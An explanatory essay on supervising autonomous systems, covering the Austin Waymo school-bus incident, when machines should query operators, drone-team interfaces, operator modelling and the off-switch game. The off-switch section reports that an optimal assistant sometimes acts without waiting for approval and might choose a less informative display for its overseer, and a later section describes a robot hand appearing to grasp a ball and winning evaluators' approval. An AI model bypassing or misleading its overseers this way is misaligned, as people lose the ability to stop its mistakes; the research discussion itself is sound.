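In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a person gave false information to an automated driving system, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account released on 3 March.

At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The stopped Waymo contacted remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice, with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

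Another car passed the bus, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, as did a car behind it. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and none of them crashed.

The NTSB account shows that the agent's answer was wrong and that the car moved after receiving it. The street was in clear daylight, but the account doesn't cover which images the agent saw on screen or for how long. The agent would have needed another view if a passing car had hidden the stop arms, or more time if they had only a moment to look.

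The wording may have contributed too. The question covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so "no" could mean that it is some other vehicle or that it is a school bus with its signals off. If the car had asked the two questions separately, its software could have compared each answer with what its cameras showed.

The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the robotaxi's question. That is plausible, since moving traffic suggests that the road is open, but the NTSB does not say why the robotaxi asked.

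It is also unknown why the agent's answer outweighed whatever had made the car stop. The agent only gives advice and the car still does the driving, so its software must have had some rule for combining the "No" with its own reason for stopping. The car might even have driven on without an answer. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because of a defect that could make them pass school buses after first slowing or stopping, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo said that every affected car had the corrected software by mid-November, two months before the Austin case. If the correction didn't fully work, the agent's mistake may have been only one of two causes.

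The NTSB is also investigating a similar event in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which oversees vehicle recalls, began to review whether the December recall had fixed the defect. The agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported the repair complete, Claims Journal reports. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the NTSB's investigation should take 12 to 14 months, so the board may not determine a probable cause until 2027.

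### When a machine should ask

A machine should ask the operator a question when the answer is expected to prevent more loss than the delay and the demand on the operator's attention would cause. Eric Horvitz applied similar reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) to office software that has to choose between acting, asking and leaving the user alone.

Suppose a driverless car has stopped near a bus, and its software estimates a 20 per cent chance that the bus is a school bus with active signals. The penalties in this example are invented. Passing an active school bus carries an average penalty of 1,000 points, because it could kill a child. Waiting for a bus that isn't active carries a penalty of 10 points for the delay. Asking a question carries a penalty of 1 point for the time and attention it takes.

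If the car drives on without asking, its expected loss is 20 per cent of 1,000, or 200 points. If it waits without asking, its expected loss is 80 per cent of 10, or 8 points. A car that can't ask should therefore wait. Asking an infallible agent would take 1 point and could save the car those 8 points.

Real agents make mistakes. Suppose that the agent never takes an inactive bus for an active one, but sometimes misses active signals, and that the car always does what the answer implies:

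| What the car does | Expected cost in points |
|---|---|
| Drives on without asking | 200 |
| Waits without asking | 8 |
| Asks an agent who misses 1 active bus in 100 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Asks an agent who misses 5 active buses in 100 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

If the car's designers assume the 1 per cent miss rate, they will expect each question to save 5 points compared with waiting. Asking becomes worse than waiting once the miss rate exceeds 3.5 per cent. If the true rate is 5 per cent, each question loses 3 points, so the car would do better never to ask, even though the agent catches 95 per cent of active buses.

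The loss arises because the car obeys the answer. If it treated the answer as evidence instead, a "No" from the less reliable agent would lower the chance of an active bus from 20 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. Driving on would then lose about 12 points and waiting about 10, so the car should still wait. It would also wait after a "Yes", so asking this agent would only take up the agent's time. A "No" from the more reliable agent would lower the chance to about 0.25 per cent, and the car should then drive on.

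The designers could also require a "No" from two agents before the car moves. If the agents' errors were independent, both would miss only one active bus in 400, and the expected loss would be 2.5 points, including 2 for the questions. But if both look at the same picture and a tree hides the stop arm, they will probably make the same mistake.

The car also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of its own uncertainty. If it estimated a 90 per cent chance that the signals were active, it would lose only 1 point on average by waiting, and even an infallible agent wouldn't be worth asking. Any judgment of the Austin car's decision to ask therefore depends partly on how uncertain the car was.

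A question burdens the operator more when many cars send questions at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut, or when she has to leave another urgent problem to answer. Her reliability also varies. A machine might try to estimate it from her past answers, but she may do worse than her average on the unclear cases that machines send her.

### Mixed initiative

In a mixed-initiative design, either the person or the machine can start an exchange or take the next step, depending on which is better placed. The machine therefore needs a practical way to decide when to start an exchange.

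Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, propose that a drone should ask the operator for help when there is reason to think its vision is unreliable. In their example, a drone detects a possible victim with a confidence score of 0.43. Because vision software can give wrong answers with high confidence in conditions missing from its training images, such as snow, the drone would also compare the current scene with those images. If they differed too much, the operator would temporarily move from on the loop to in the loop. If several drones needed her at once, the system would send her the most important cases, and the other drones would make the best decisions they could until she was free. The proposal is untested, but it addresses a real weakness in the rule for asking, which fails if the machine's estimate is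 20 per cent when it should be 60.

*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes tests for when a drone searching for missing people must consult the operator. The software keeps a probability for each of five search strategies, such as following trails or searching the water. If one strategy clearly leads, for example with 65 per cent, a drone may follow it without asking but needs approval to leave it. If several are nearly tied, for example four strategies between 21 and 23 per cent, the drone may switch among them and only has to notify the operator. The software also weighs benefits against drawbacks, so a drone may make a two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree without asking.

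The drones thus ask less when their software is most divided. That is reasonable if the operator has no more information than the drones, since her answer would be little better than a guess, but less so if she has just spoken to the missing child's parents. A better test for whether to ask would include how likely she is to have information the drones lack.

In one simulated search for a lost girl, a drone found a red hat at the edge of a lake. The operator approved switching to a water search, and a drone then found the girl on the shore. Cleland-Huang and colleagues had placed the clues along plausible routes and set many of the probabilities by their own judgment. The simulation therefore shows that the software follows its rules, but gives little evidence that those rules make it ask the operator at the right moments.

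It also exposed a delay, because a large language model interprets each clue in stages that each took 30 to 45 seconds. The software completes five stages before deciding whether to involve a person, which takes between two and a half and nearly four minutes. That is acceptable in a search that lasts hours, but the patrol drone's operator has only twenty seconds to cancel a detour.

The machine can also offer advice without being asked. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025), one person supervised six simulated drones that searched a town for people in distress. The advising software ranked possible actions by their predicted long-term effect and suggested up to three, which the operator could ignore. Of the 40 participants, some worked without advice and supplied data for the software, and the rest did two 20-minute searches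 with advice and two without. Barr and colleagues report significantly better performance with the advice.

When a drone in this system detects a person with fairly high confidence, it stops and waits for the operator. If its confidence is lower, it keeps scanning around the spot and sends an alert that expires, so the operator can look if she has time. An early version showed the drones' alerts and the software's advice in separate tabs, and operators felt so pressed to answer the alerts that they often missed important advice. The researchers then put both in one list, in different colours.

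### Plays

A play is a prepared plan for several vehicles, named after the set moves of a sports team. At the patrol site, the operator might call "inspect the north gate". One drone would fly in close, another would keep watch from above, and a third would cover the stretch of fence that the others had left unwatched. The operator gives the system a goal and perhaps some limits, and it proposes a division of the work that she can accept or change. This takes her far less time than drawing three routes.

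IMPACT, a US military research system from the 2010s, applied this idea to mixed teams of air, ground and surface vehicles under one operator. The operator picked a play and a place, and the software recommended vehicles and routes. The experiment by Mercado and colleagues, in which people chose between two plans for such a fleet, was part of this project. It tested how well people judge a proposed plan, which is only one step in calling a play.

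Parasuraman and colleagues (2005) tested plays more directly in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Robots*. People supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They did best when they could both use plays and control individual robots directly, although they reported a slightly higher workload. In a further experiment, people did better with flexible interfaces than with restricted ones when supervising four robots, but not eight. Choosing how to give a command also takes attention, and people supervising eight robots may have had too little to spare.

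### Observability, predictability and directability

*Coactive Design* (Johnson et al., 2014) starts from what people and robots need from each other to work together. Observability means each can see the relevant parts of the other's situation and progress. For example, a robot should be able to tell whether its operator is busy. Predictability means each can foresee the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can influence what the other does.

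Their team used the method when it won the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a US government competition in which 26 teams controlled simulated disaster-response robots. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from a competition result how much of the success came from the design method and how much from the skill of the programmers and operators.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues include the same three qualities in a longer list and connect them to software. For example, DroneResponse switches off buttons for commands that a drone can't currently carry out, so the operator doesn't try to direct it in ways that won't work.

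In Austin, the car's message let the agent observe that it needed help, but the agent may not have known that the car had already stopped, or that it would move if the agent answered "No". An agent who expected the car to stay put until the road was clear would have had less reason to check the road again. A screen showing "if you answer No, the car will pass the bus" would have made the consequence predictable. Agents can also give directions that are much more explicit than a yes or no. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, a remote agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB.

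### Handovers between operators

Most of these exchanges are designed for one operator who stays at the screen. When her shift ends, the next operator can see where the drones are, but not what she has allowed them to do. Suppose she let the patrol drone cross the school field because the school was closed for the day. When her replacement arrives the next morning, the children are back and the permission still stands. Such permissions would be safer if they expired at the end of a shift unless the next operator renewed them.

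The handover should also cover unanswered questions, commands that a drone hasn't finished and the reasons for unusual settings. When agents share a queue of requests, a handover can happen within minutes, when a car's second question reaches an agent who hasn't seen the first. That agent needs the first answer and the picture it was based on.

In April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after the pilot's console locked up and he switched control to a second one without first matching its lever positions. One of the second console's levers was set to fuel cut-off, so the engine stopped. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to follow the checklist for switching consoles. A console that could not take control until its levers matched would have been a stronger safeguard than the checklist.

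### Teammate or subordinate

Cleland-Huang and colleagues want machines to be partners and not just tools. Their example is again a drone that could deliver a flotation device. An on-the-loop operator can cancel the delivery after the drone has started it. In a team, the person and the drone decide together beforehand, using the victim's position from the drone and the rescuers' knowledge that their boat is about to arrive. A device dropped at that point could get in the rescuers' way, and a cancel button would help only if a busy rescuer noticed the delivery in time.

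The first argument for plain supervision concerns responsibility. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues against treating machines as teammates, because people remain responsible for what the machines do. A joint decision can obscure that responsibility. In Austin, the agent had told the car that the signals were off, but could have assumed that the car would check them itself.

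Teamwork also takes time and attention. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey, lists reliable communication and a balanced workload among the main difficulties for teams that include drones. A supervisor can send drones home over a poor link, but needs a better one to discuss their plans with them.

The strongest evidence for making authority clear comes from cases in which person and machine work against each other. Cleland-Huang and colleagues call this a tug-of-war and cite the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. In their milder example, glare from a river disturbs a drone's sensors and triggers an emergency landing. The operator orders the drone to climb, but once its own control resumes, it starts to land again. Their simple remedy is to detect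 the cycle and restrict the drone's autonomy until a person restores it, so even this design for teamwork puts the person in charge when the two can't agree.

A system can have rich communication and clear authority, and most systems probably need both. But final authority doesn't always have to belong to the person. A car could stay stopped until both its software and the agent found no active signals. Under that rule, a mistaken "No" in Austin could not have set the car moving by itself. The same rule would have kept more cars stopped at dark traffic lights in San Francisco, and it would be useless to a pilot, because an aircraft in flight can't stop and wait for agreement.

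## Why operators with limited information are hard to model

In the invented school-bus example, the car's best choice depended on how often the remote agent missed active signals. That miss rate is a very simple example of an operator model, a mathematical or computational description engineers use to predict what an operator will notice, decide and do.

With a fuller model of the operator, a designer can predict her workload before anyone builds the control room, and dispatch software can choose which of several operators to ask. A safety engineer can check whether a person and a machine together could reach a dangerous state. Software that learns from corrections can estimate what an operator objected to when she cancelled a detour. Each of these uses requires modeling a person who learned about the situation through a screen, and usually nobody has recorded which parts of the screen she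 took in.

### Inferring the operator's state from her clicks

A hidden Markov model treats an operator as moving among a few states that nobody can observe. Each state has a probability of leading to any other state and a probability of producing each visible action. From a sequence of actions, such as clicks, the model computes the probability that the operator is in each state now. Software can use these probabilities to predict her next action or detect that she is behaving unusually.

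In *Supervised vs Unsupervised Learning for Operator State Modeling in Unmanned Vehicle Settings* (2011), Boussemart, Cummings and colleagues trained models of operator state on recordings of 49 people who each supervised a simulated team of unmanned aircraft and underwater vehicles for ten minutes. A program labelled every click with a type of vehicle and a type of task, such as selecting a vehicle, moving a waypoint or searching a camera image. This gave about 3,500 events, or 71 per person.

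The researchers compared three training methods. For two, they first labelled the clicks with states they expected to find: normal navigation, monitoring, visual search and avoiding threats. The third method grouped the clicks without labels. The researchers tried 2 to 15 states for it, and four gave the best balance between fit to the data and simplicity. One of the four combined two rare activities, searches by underwater vehicles and the handling of high-altitude aircraft. The models trained on labels had no distinct state for the high-altitude aircraft, although operators needed these before they could send another aircraft to an unknown target.

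The model without labels also fitted best, meaning that it gave the highest probability to the click sequences of people left out of the training. This score ranks the models, but it is not the percentage of states they identified correctly. That percentage cannot be calculated, because nobody knows the true states. As Boussemart and colleagues point out, a person who is thinking may be solving a problem or wondering about lunch. The four states are best understood as kinds of activity, and calling them states of mind is an interpretation.

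The method also depends on frequent clicks. These participants clicked about every eight seconds, and the researchers warn that their results may not apply to people who monitor for long periods without touching anything. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80 per cent chance that an operator is watching, and that she never clicks when absent. If she clicks in 90 per cent of the minutes in which she is watching, as she might in a busy job, a single minute without a click lowers the chance that she is watching to 29 per cent. If she clicks in only 1 per cent of those minutes, as the patrol drone's operator might, a minute without a click leaves the chance at almost 80 per cent, and even an hour lowers it only to about 69 per cent, assuming that she was either watching or absent throughout.

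An ordinary hidden Markov model also doesn't account for how long an operator has been in a state. In the model, an operator who has been distracted for an hour is as likely to recover in the next minute as one who has just looked away. Researchers later extended the approach with semi-Markov models, which represent how long each state lasts.

### Choosing which operator to ask

A fleet with several operators needs a model of each. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) describes software that chooses a machine's next action and its level of autonomy together. It bases this choice on the state of the task, the state of every operator (for example busy, tired or on a poor connection) and wider conditions such as the weather. It picks the combination that should bring the greatest reward after subtracting a penalty for using the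 operators' time.

The earlier model assumed a single, perfectly consistent operator. Suppose an expert and an apprentice are each on duty half the time, and only the expert can steer a robot across ice. The earlier model would learn that the operator succeeds on ice about half the time, which is true of neither person, and would always avoid the ice. The newer model sends the robot across when the expert is on duty.

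In a simulated surveillance mission, the newer model scored 188 points on average and the earlier one 116. When operators' availability varied, the newer model settled on the best level of autonomy in 100 per cent of cases and the earlier one in 78 per cent. The operators in these tests were simulated as sets of probabilities. In a second simulation, of delivery vehicles, one operator checked actions with a consistency of 0.8 over a stable connection and 0.7 over an unstable one. The tests show that software can exploit differences between operators that it can already detect, but not that real operators differ in such orderly ways.

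Mahmud and colleagues also assume that the software can always observe each operator's state, which is plausible for "busy" or "disconnected" but much less so for "tired". Costen and colleagues dropped this assumption in a 2022 model that tracks the probability of each state an operator might be in and uses those probabilities to decide who should have control. But they assume that each operator follows a fixed policy while in control, and their model gives control entirely to one party at a time.

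For on-the-loop supervision, Mahmud and colleagues give an example that amounts to this formula:

chance of an outcome = P(silence) × chance if the machine continues + P(override) × chance if the operator takes over

The middle term, the chance of a given outcome if the machine continues, is the same as it would be with nobody watching, so the operator's silence doesn't change the estimate of how the action will turn out. This is reasonable if the machine's description of the situation includes everything she reacts to. But if she can see children on the school field and the machine can't, her silence should raise the estimated chance of a good outcome, and the formula leaves that out.

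### Proving that a person and a machine are safe together

Safety engineers also use operator models in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a given property. The inputs are descriptions of the machine, its surroundings and the operator, and a property such as "the drone never crosses the school field during lessons". The output is either a proof that the property holds or a sequence of events that violates it. A simulation, by contrast, tests only the scenarios that somebody runs.

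*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) compares 12 models or groups of models. Four describe a task as a hierarchy of steps, and two of these also include human errors. The rest deal with matters such as reasoning, workload and beliefs. Only one can handle probabilities and only three can represent what the operator believes. None can do both, which makes it hard to model operators with limited information, because their beliefs are uncertain and may be false.

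One of the three models of belief reproduced accident investigators' conclusion that the pilots of Air France Flight 447 did not believe any of the signals on their displays just before the 2009 crash. Another can represent a pilot who doesn't know the state of the aircraft and doesn't know that he doesn't know. However, in the standard logic of knowledge, people know every consequence of what they know. In this logic, a drone operator who knew the route and the school timetable would also know that children were under the route. Real operators often fail to make that connection, and researchers have proposed several changes to the logic to address this.

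Beliefs also multiply the number of cases to check. Wang and Pinto argue that simple automation can be designed without modeling beliefs, because engineers can program each case separately. More autonomous machines require reasoning about what the machine and the person each know, and about what each believes the other knows. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the field is in use, can combine in 1,024 ways. If the operator can believe, disbelieve or be unsure of each fact, the facts and beliefs can combine in about 60 million ways. Adding what the machine thinks the operator believes, again with three options for each fact, raises the total to about 3.6 trillion.

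Even with enough computing power, a modeller would still have to find out what the operator believes. Suppose she lets a patrol drone fly towards a school field. She may think the school is closed, may not have noticed the field, or may expect the drone to turn in time, and her recorded clicks would be the same in each case. Measuring her performance may not help much either. Wang and Pinto note that operators often try harder when a task becomes more difficult, so her results can stay the same while she approaches her limit.

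### What silence means

An operator on the loop rarely intervenes, so nearly all the evidence about her comes from times when she did nothing. She may have checked the system's action and approved of it, she may not have been looking, or she may have looked at a screen that didn't show the problem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of the drone's actions are wrong and the operator catches 40 per cent of those. Out of 10,000 actions, 500 are wrong, and she stops 200 of them. If she never stops a good action, 9,800 actions go ahead, of which 300 are wrong. An action she doesn't stop therefore has about a 3.1 per cent chance of being wrong, down from 5 per cent, so her silence is some evidence that the action is right but is far from approval.

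Operators who catch 40 per cent of errors can miss the rest for different reasons. If an operator looks at only half of the actions but catches 80 per cent of the errors she looks at, her problem is inattention. An eye tracker would then be valuable, because the chance of error is about 1 per cent when she looked and said nothing, but still 5 per cent when she didn't look. A second operator who worked independently in the same way would lower the chance of error after both stayed silent to about 1.9 per cent.

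Now suppose that she looks at every action and catches every error the screen reveals, but it reveals only 40 per cent of them. The chance of error after silence is again 3.1 per cent, but an eye tracker would add nothing because she is always looking. A second operator with the same screen would add nothing either. The site needs a better map or another camera, but it couldn't learn this from the number of overrides.

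In practice the site wouldn't know the 5 per cent or the 40 per cent, only that she stopped 200 actions out of 10,000. The record would look the same if the drone made 250 errors and she caught 80 per cent of them, or if it made 2,000 and she caught 10 per cent. In the first case 0.5 per cent of the actions she didn't stop would be wrong, and in the second 18 per cent would be. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the record of overrides.

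The ambiguity does more harm if software learns from the record. A program that treats silence as approval would count 9,800 examples as approved, including 300 that are wrong. Random mistakes might partly cancel out. But if the operator missed them because her map omitted a footpath, all 300 would be detours over that footpath, and the program would learn that flying low over walkers is acceptable.

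### Too few corrections, from the wrong cases

Overrides are more informative than silence, but they are rare. Suppose a patrol drone makes 1,000 detours a year and its operators cancel 20. The site's managers want to know how cancellations differ between day and night, dry and wet weather, and the two operators. That makes eight combinations, with an average of two or three cancellations in each. If one operator saw 25 detours on wet nights and cancelled none, her true cancellation rate on such nights could still plausibly be as high as 11 per cent.

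The operator is also more likely to cancel when something catches her eye, so a model trained on her cancellations will describe how she handles conspicuous errors, such as a path drawn straight through a building, better than how she handles subtle ones. Collecting more of the same data would make the model's estimates more precise without making them more representative.

Mahmud and colleagues prove that their software will eventually learn the best level of autonomy for each operator in each state. The proof requires enough feedback in every situation, with each response drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Operators who rarely intervene provide feedback slowly, and the distribution may change before the software has learned it.

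### People change, partly because of the model

An operator who catches 40 per cent of errors in her first month may catch only 20 per cent after half a year without a serious failure. The chance of an error when she stays silent would then be 4.0 per cent, but a model fitted in the first month would still give 3.1. Fatigue can also lower her detection rate within a shift, and practice can raise it. In one experiment that Wang and Pinto describe, temporary faults lowered people's trust in automation even though the faults had no lasting effect on the process. Ten-minute sessions like those of Boussemart and colleagues can't reveal much about changes over hours or months.

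Stress can change how an operator decides as well as how quickly. Firouznia, Peng and Hui (2018), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks*, distinguish between weighing all the available cues and relying on one or two. People tend towards a few cues when information is poor or time is short. In their model, each cue has a validity, which is the probability that a choice based on it is correct. The weight of a cue is

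weight = e^(gain × validity) / the sum of e^(gain × validity) over all cues

and stress can raise the gain. Suppose the camera image has a validity of 0.9, the map 0.7 and the wind reading 0.6. These values and the gains below are invented.

| Cue | Weight at a gain of 1 | Weight at a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 39% | 84% |
| Map | 32% | 11% |
| Wind reading | 29% | 4% |

On a quiet afternoon, this operator would probably use the map and notice the school. In an emergency, she might decide almost entirely from the camera image, even with the same screen and training. A model fitted only to quiet afternoons would predict that she checks the map in an emergency too. The link between gain and strategy is a hypothesis that Firouznia and colleagues took from earlier research and built into a controller that divides tasks between the automation and the supervisor. Such a controller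 would need to estimate her stress while she works.

Operators also adapt to the system that models them, so a model that was accurate can become inaccurate once its output is used. Suppose the drone slows down whenever an eye tracker detects that the operator has looked away. She may come to rely on this and look away more often. If her employer uses the tracker to judge her work, she may learn to keep her eyes on the map while thinking about something else.

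Mahmud and colleagues' model allows for one form of adaptation, in which an operator's state can depend on what the machine does. For example, an alert about a hazardous area may make a distracted operator attentive. But designers have to specify such a response in advance or learn it from data, and old data don't include the habits that a new system creates. Crandall and colleagues' fleet model failed in a similar way when it assumed that operators would keep their habits after their vehicles became more independent.

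### The partially observable off-switch game

Suppose the operator is perfectly rational, always answers, and wants exactly what the machine is built to achieve. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple game to show that the machine will always let her decide if she knows everything relevant and the machine is uncertain about what she wants. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail under partial observability, where a decision-maker sees only part of the state on which the right decision depends.

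In the game, a person and an AI assistant each receive a private observation. The assistant then acts at once, shuts itself down, or waits for the person, who allows the action or switches the assistant off. Both players receive the same payoff, so neither can gain while the other loses. The delay from waiting does not itself reduce the payoff.

In their main example, the person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, but can't tell what kind of code the assistant has. The assistant can see whether the code is legacy or modern, but not which version she runs. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0. Running it has these payoffs:

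| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide from the version alone. With version 1.0, the code would yield +3 or −5, an average of −1, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it would yield −1 or +5, an average of +2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code immediately and waiting only when the code is modern. Running legacy code brings +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. When the assistant waits, the person can infer that the code is modern, so she allows it on version 2.0 and refuses it on version 1.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair of strategies. The assistant therefore bypasses a rational person whose goals it shares, even though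 she could have prevented its mistake of running legacy code on version 2.0.

If the assistant could tell the person which code it has, it could always wait, and she would allow only the two good combinations, for a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, always deferring is optimal if the assistant can communicate its whole observation. The same is true if the person already knows everything the assistant knows.

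A little communication doesn't always bring the players closer to that result, however. Garber and colleagues prove that adding a single message can turn an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does. A milder case with invented payoffs shows how this can happen. The assistant sees which of three scripts it has, the person sees which of three computers she is using, and all nine combinations are equally likely:

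| | Script A | Script B | Script C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | +4 | −2 | +2 |
| Computer 2 | −2 | +4 | +2 |
| Computer 3 | −5 | −5 | −1 |

Without messages, the assistant does best by always waiting. The person allows any script on computers 1 and 2, and the nine combinations total 8 points.

With two possible messages, the assistant can use one for script A, which the person allows only on computer 1, and the other for script B, which she allows only on computer 2. These two scripts bring 4 points each. If the assistant also deferred on script C, it would have to reuse one of the messages, and the best total would be 10. Running script C at once brings 3 points, for a total of 11, so the optimal assistant stops deferring on one script in three. With a third message, it would defer every time again, for a total of 12.

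Giving the person more information can also make the assistant defer to her less often. In another version of the file game, the assistant always waits for her approval when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best strategy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. Her approval is now more useful in some cases, and the assistant asks only in those cases.

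Garber and colleagues also consider a person who ignores what she could infer from the assistant's decision to wait. Giving her better information can then make the players do worse, so an assistant that could choose her display might have a reason to choose the less informative one.

These results make it harder to model an operator from past requests. In the game with three scripts, a person on computer 2 who knows only that the assistant is waiting should agree. Once the assistant can send its two messages, she should agree only if she receives the message for script B. Her goals and her knowledge of computers haven't changed, but a model fitted to her earlier answers would now be wrong.

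Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff may not include everything the person values, so a higher payoff is not always a good reason to let the assistant act. For example, a company might accept a slightly lower average payoff to keep the ability to stop every deletion. Their proofs also assume a single round, a shared payoff and a person whose attention is free. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The game also has no on-the-loop option, in which the action goes ahead if the person stays silent. Adding one would make no difference to a person who always answers in time, as the game assumes. The game therefore leaves out the problem that matters most for a tired or busy operator, which is failing to answer in time.

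### Modelling what an evaluator believes

Some AI systems learn from people's judgments of their behaviour, and these judgments can rest on false beliefs. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. When the hand was only in front of the ball, it seemed from their viewpoint to be holding it, so they sometimes approved and the training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

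Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting an evaluator's judgment as a response to the behaviour she believed she saw. If she approved because she thought a robot hand had grasped a ball, her approval is evidence that she values grasping.

Their theory describes behaviour by features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability. The evaluator gives each feature a weight, which may be negative:

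true value = the sum of (actual strength of each feature × its weight)

evaluator's score = the sum of (believed strength of each feature × its weight)

The software uses the scores and a model of the evaluator's beliefs to work out the weights from the second equation, then uses those weights in the first. Suppose an evaluator gives 5 points to valid code because she has missed a vulnerability in it. If the model wrongly showed her as aware of the vulnerability, the software would infer that valid but vulnerable code is worth 5 points, whereas with a correct model it infers only that validity is worth 5 points.

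That still leaves the weight of a vulnerability unknown. Lang and Forré describe a case in which the evaluator notices no vulnerability in any of the code she sees. Her scores are then compatible with any weight, and software that guessed badly could reward vulnerabilities. If she also gives −15 points to valid code with an obvious vulnerability, the software can work out that a vulnerability is worth −20. It can then calculate that the code she gave 5 points, whose vulnerability she missed, is really worth −15 to her, even if she never finds the mistake. In general, the uncertainty disappears if her beliefs about the examples, taken in combination, cover every mixture of features that the system's behaviour can have.

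The basic theory makes demanding assumptions. It requires a known list of features, a correct model of what the evaluator believes about each example, exact numerical scores, and values that add up feature by feature. The last assumption would fail for someone who minds a low-flying drone in the dark much more than the separate weights for low flight and darkness imply.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody can know another person's beliefs exactly, so they weaken this requirement. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model allows. They suggest building such models from foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), because their internal representations may contain the features that people use. A broader model often leaves more uncertainty than the true one, and never less, so the software may need more judgments to remove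 it. The work is theoretical, and the suggestion still needs to be tested with people.

An on-the-loop operator would be harder to interpret than these evaluators, since she gives no scores and is usually silent. A wrong model of her beliefs could also cause harm. Suppose she cancels a detour because she has seen children on the field, but the software's model of her wrongly implies that she can't see the field in enough detail to spot them. The software might attribute the cancellation to something else, such as a dislike of turning east, and fly over the children next time. A method for discounting mistaken feedback can also discount correct feedback, so the machine should obey the cancellation before trying to interpret it.

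### Working with an uncertain model

The most direct remedy is to record what the operator could see. A log of the screen, including the age of each image and which map layers were visible, would show whether the school field was displayed. An eye tracker could record whether she looked at it. Together they help distinguish ignorance from inattention, which the record of overrides can't do. They still don't show whether she understood what she saw, and she may reasonably object to a camera that tracks her eyes all day.

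A designer can also estimate a range for the operator's behaviour instead of predicting it exactly. If the patrol drone's operator catches between 20 and 60 per cent of errors, the chance that the drone has made an error when the operator stays silent is between 2.1 and 4.0 per cent. That range is precise enough for a site that can tolerate 5 per cent, but a site that can tolerate only 3 per cent needs either a better model of the operator or a better drone.

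The strictest bound assumes nothing about the operator. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot misjudges what the automation is doing. Wang and Pinto describe analyses of it that leave out the pilot's mind and examine the unexpected inputs that could trigger a mode. Similarly, an engineer might prove that the drone will stay off the school field whichever buttons the operator presses, provided that the map and the position sensor are right. Such a proof stays valid when she is tired, distrustful or new to the job. But it leaves out anything she notices, so it can't justify a system whose safety depends on her noticing.

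A designer can test a system with several operator models instead of relying on a single prediction or making no assumptions. One simulated operator might rarely look, another might look at everything but trust the map, and a third might cancel too much. A design that is acceptable with all three is safer than one tuned to their average. NASA once had five teams use different modelling tools to predict pilots' performance and errors during landing and taxiing. But agreement between models is reassuring only if they don't all miss the same thing. If all three simulated operators see the same incomplete map, the tests won't reveal what it leaves out.

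Asking the operator directly can settle some of what a model would otherwise have to guess. The drone could ask "Is the school field in use?" instead of estimating whether she knows. But each question takes attention and changes what it is meant to measure, because an operator who hadn't thought about the field will now look at it. Questionnaires after a shift interrupt less, and researchers have proposed using them to learn how operators think a machine works. Wang and Pinto still count learning this accurately among the unsolved problems. In some cases, predicting what will help is enough, as with the advising software of Barr and colleagues.

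A site can also check a random sample of the actions that the operator let pass. In the invented record of 10,000 actions, reviewers might examine 200 of the 9,800 she let pass, using better information than she had, such as a visit to the spot. If they found six errors, the true error rate among the 9,800 would probably be between about 1 and 6 per cent. Given her 200 overrides, she would then be catching between about a quarter and two-thirds of all errors. A sample of 2,000 with 60 errors would narrow that range to between about 35 and 47 per cent, but would take ten times as much work. A site that can't check that many should assume the lower end of the wider range when it decides what the drone may do without approval.

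## Why weapons are moving from approval to supervision

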